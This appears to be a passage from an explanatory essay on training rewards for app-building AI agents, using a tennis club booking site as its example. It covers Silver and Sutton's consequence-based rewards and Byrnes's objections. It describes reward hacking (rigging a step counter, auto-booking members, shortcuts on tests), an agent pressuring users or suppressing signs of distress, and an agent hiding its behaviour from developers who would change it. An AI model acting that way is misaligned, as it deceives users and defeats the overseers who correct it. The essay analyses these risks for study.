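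Learning to repair software does not automatically teach a model everything it needs to build an application. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by only 2.8 percentage points on SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, but by 42.7 points on Vibe Code Bench, which tests building applications. Part of that gap may be because MiniMax M2.5 could not see images of the pages in its browser.

Developers can also make approximate rewards more useful. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) describes several methods, including starting with a finished piece of work and removing part of it. For example, a developer can take a completed change to a program, delete the new code, keep the tests and ask a model to restore what is missing. The developer knows that a solution exists and can use the tests to recognise one. *WebVibe* used the same idea when it built each site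 before writing the request.

Another method is to have several models read the record of a finished attempt and look for the point where it went wrong, which is easier once the consequences are known. Developers then turn these compute-heavy analyses into short rubric questions that a judge can apply to new attempts with less compute. If a site double-booked a court because it checked for free slots too early, the new question might be whether the site checks again just before it stores the booking. Brown also recommends short training runs whose main purpose is to find faults in the reward, since some appear only when a model begins to exploit them.

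Records of real use help developers decide what to train on, because they contain the requests people make, including vague ones, and show where agents fail. But the records don't include a judgment of which results were good, so someone still has to interpret them, as the Qwen team did with its engineers' complaints.

A flawed evaluator can be useful even when it isn't used to train the agent. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a critic that reviews an agent's work as a demanding client would. The agent keeps revising until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The researchers found that this improved results because agents overrate their own work, but they did not publish a comparison with and without the critic.

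Nobody outside the companies knows how much each of these routes contributes to the best models. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't say how much each contributed. Brown gives no breakdown either. In one project Brown discusses, which generates tasks for agents that use tools, the improvements on other benchmarks came from imitating good attempts, while the only reported gain from reinforcement learning was a higher training reward. Results from published experiments on websites also differ. Imitation produced most of the functional gain in *WebGen-R1*, while reinforcement learning produced most of the gain on one of *WebVibe*'s benchmarks.

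### Rewards from consequences in the world

All these methods rely on people's judgement or on existing work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton propose rewards based on measurements from the world, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and heart rate. An agent could act, wait for these measurements and learn from them, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games.

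No single measurement suits every request, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines them to fit the user's goal. If the goal is to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. In a simplified form,

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, m_k$$

where $m_k$ are the measurements and $w_k$ the weights the network gives them. The user says from time to time how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the weights. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of learning from measurements.

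Byrnes objects that this doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reward. An agent rewarded for steps taken could attach the step counter to a machine that shakes paint cans. If the user's satisfaction is part of the reward, a powerful agent could pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every available combination rewards something harmful. Even with a better reward, an agent would still plan using its value function, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, as KataGo's was when it built its doomed ring of stones.

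Silver has acknowledged that making such a system safe still requires a lot of research. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that an agent turning the world into paperclips would notice people's distress and change course. Byrnes replies that the agent would be rewarded for suppressing the signs of distress, even if people were still distressed.

### Bookings and renewals as a reward

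For the tennis club, the obvious measurement is the number of bookings. It is easy to collect automatically and related to what the club wants. It also captures information that no test suite has, since bookings will drop if the Tuesday doubles group gives up on the site. But it has the same weakness as paying a developer by the share of hours booked. A site could increase bookings without getting more people to play by automatically booking every member's usual hour each week unless the member remembers to opt out.

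The annual membership renewal rate is harder to manipulate, but it is slow to measure and depends on much besides the site. Suppose 80 per cent of members normally renew and a better site would raise this to 85 per cent. For the difference to equal two standard errors, about 460 members would have to use each site for a year. Most tennis clubs have fewer members than that, and the result could still be due to a wet summer or a new coach.

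Silver and Sutton's feedback step would help here. After a month, the committee would complain about the empty courts, and the network could give less weight to bookings and more to members who turn up. This would improve on a fixed reward, but only if someone had installed a way of recording who turns up and the committee noticed the problem. The leak of members' phone numbers would not affect bookings or renewals until someone misused the numbers, and perhaps not even then.

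Byrnes's most alarming examples involve an agent acting freely in the world over a long period. A model that builds a site in a sandbox can't threaten the members, so the likely harm is an annoying or manipulative site. The objection still holds in this milder form, because someone has to decide which consequences count, however many are measured.

### Speed, the highest level and trustworthiness

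A poor evaluator could slow a model's progress, limit how good it eventually becomes, or make its work harder to trust. The evidence differs for each.

Evaluation slows training, but it is getting cheaper. The November changes cut Vals AI's cost of evaluating an application by 85 to 90 per cent, to about $2. At that price, judging the 12,700 attempts of an average Amazon training run would cost about $25,000 instead of $180,000. The published figures on agreement with people are for the older judge, so the saving is real only if the new one is at least as accurate. Building applications faster would also shorten training. A run of 260 updates would take about a week if each build took 41 minutes, compared with almost two weeks at the speed of GPT-5.3-Codex. Faster building can't speed up consequences such as membership renewals.

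Models show no sign yet of reaching a limit, and scores on the Remote Labor Index and Vibe Code Bench are still rising. But neither benchmark could reveal a limit above the level of a good professional, because the Remote Labor Index only measures whether the work is at least as good as the professional's, and Vibe Code Bench stops at 100 per cent of the tests. Such a limit is plausible where people supply the reward, since an improvement that no judge can recognise earns no reward. A program trained on Go experts' opinions, for example, might have learned not to play Move 37. This is the best argument for Silver and Sutton's proposal, because a reward based on measured consequences can reinforce a good decision that nobody understands. Byrnes notes that another group at DeepMind, Silver's employer at the time, treats such decisions as a danger to avoid.

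The evidence for a limit on trustworthiness is much stronger. The automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index overestimated newer models by a factor of two or three, and coding agents trained on tests learned to take shortcuts. In these conditions, a model can become more capable while it gets harder to tell which of its results are good. Byrnes similarly argues that the lack of a safe reward won't stop companies from building agents that do well on benchmarks and make a lot of money.

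For now, developers deal with bad behaviour by training a model, seeing what it does, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time but to fail once an agent can foresee that its developers will change it and can hide what it is doing. A commenter on the essay suggests that companies may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, since a model that cheats is less useful. Byrnes agrees that companies can train current models not to lie and cheat flagrantly, because feedback on that is readily available. Feedback on subtler cheating is much harder to get. For example, GPT-5.5's bathroom picture looked fine, and a busy client might never have opened the 3D file.
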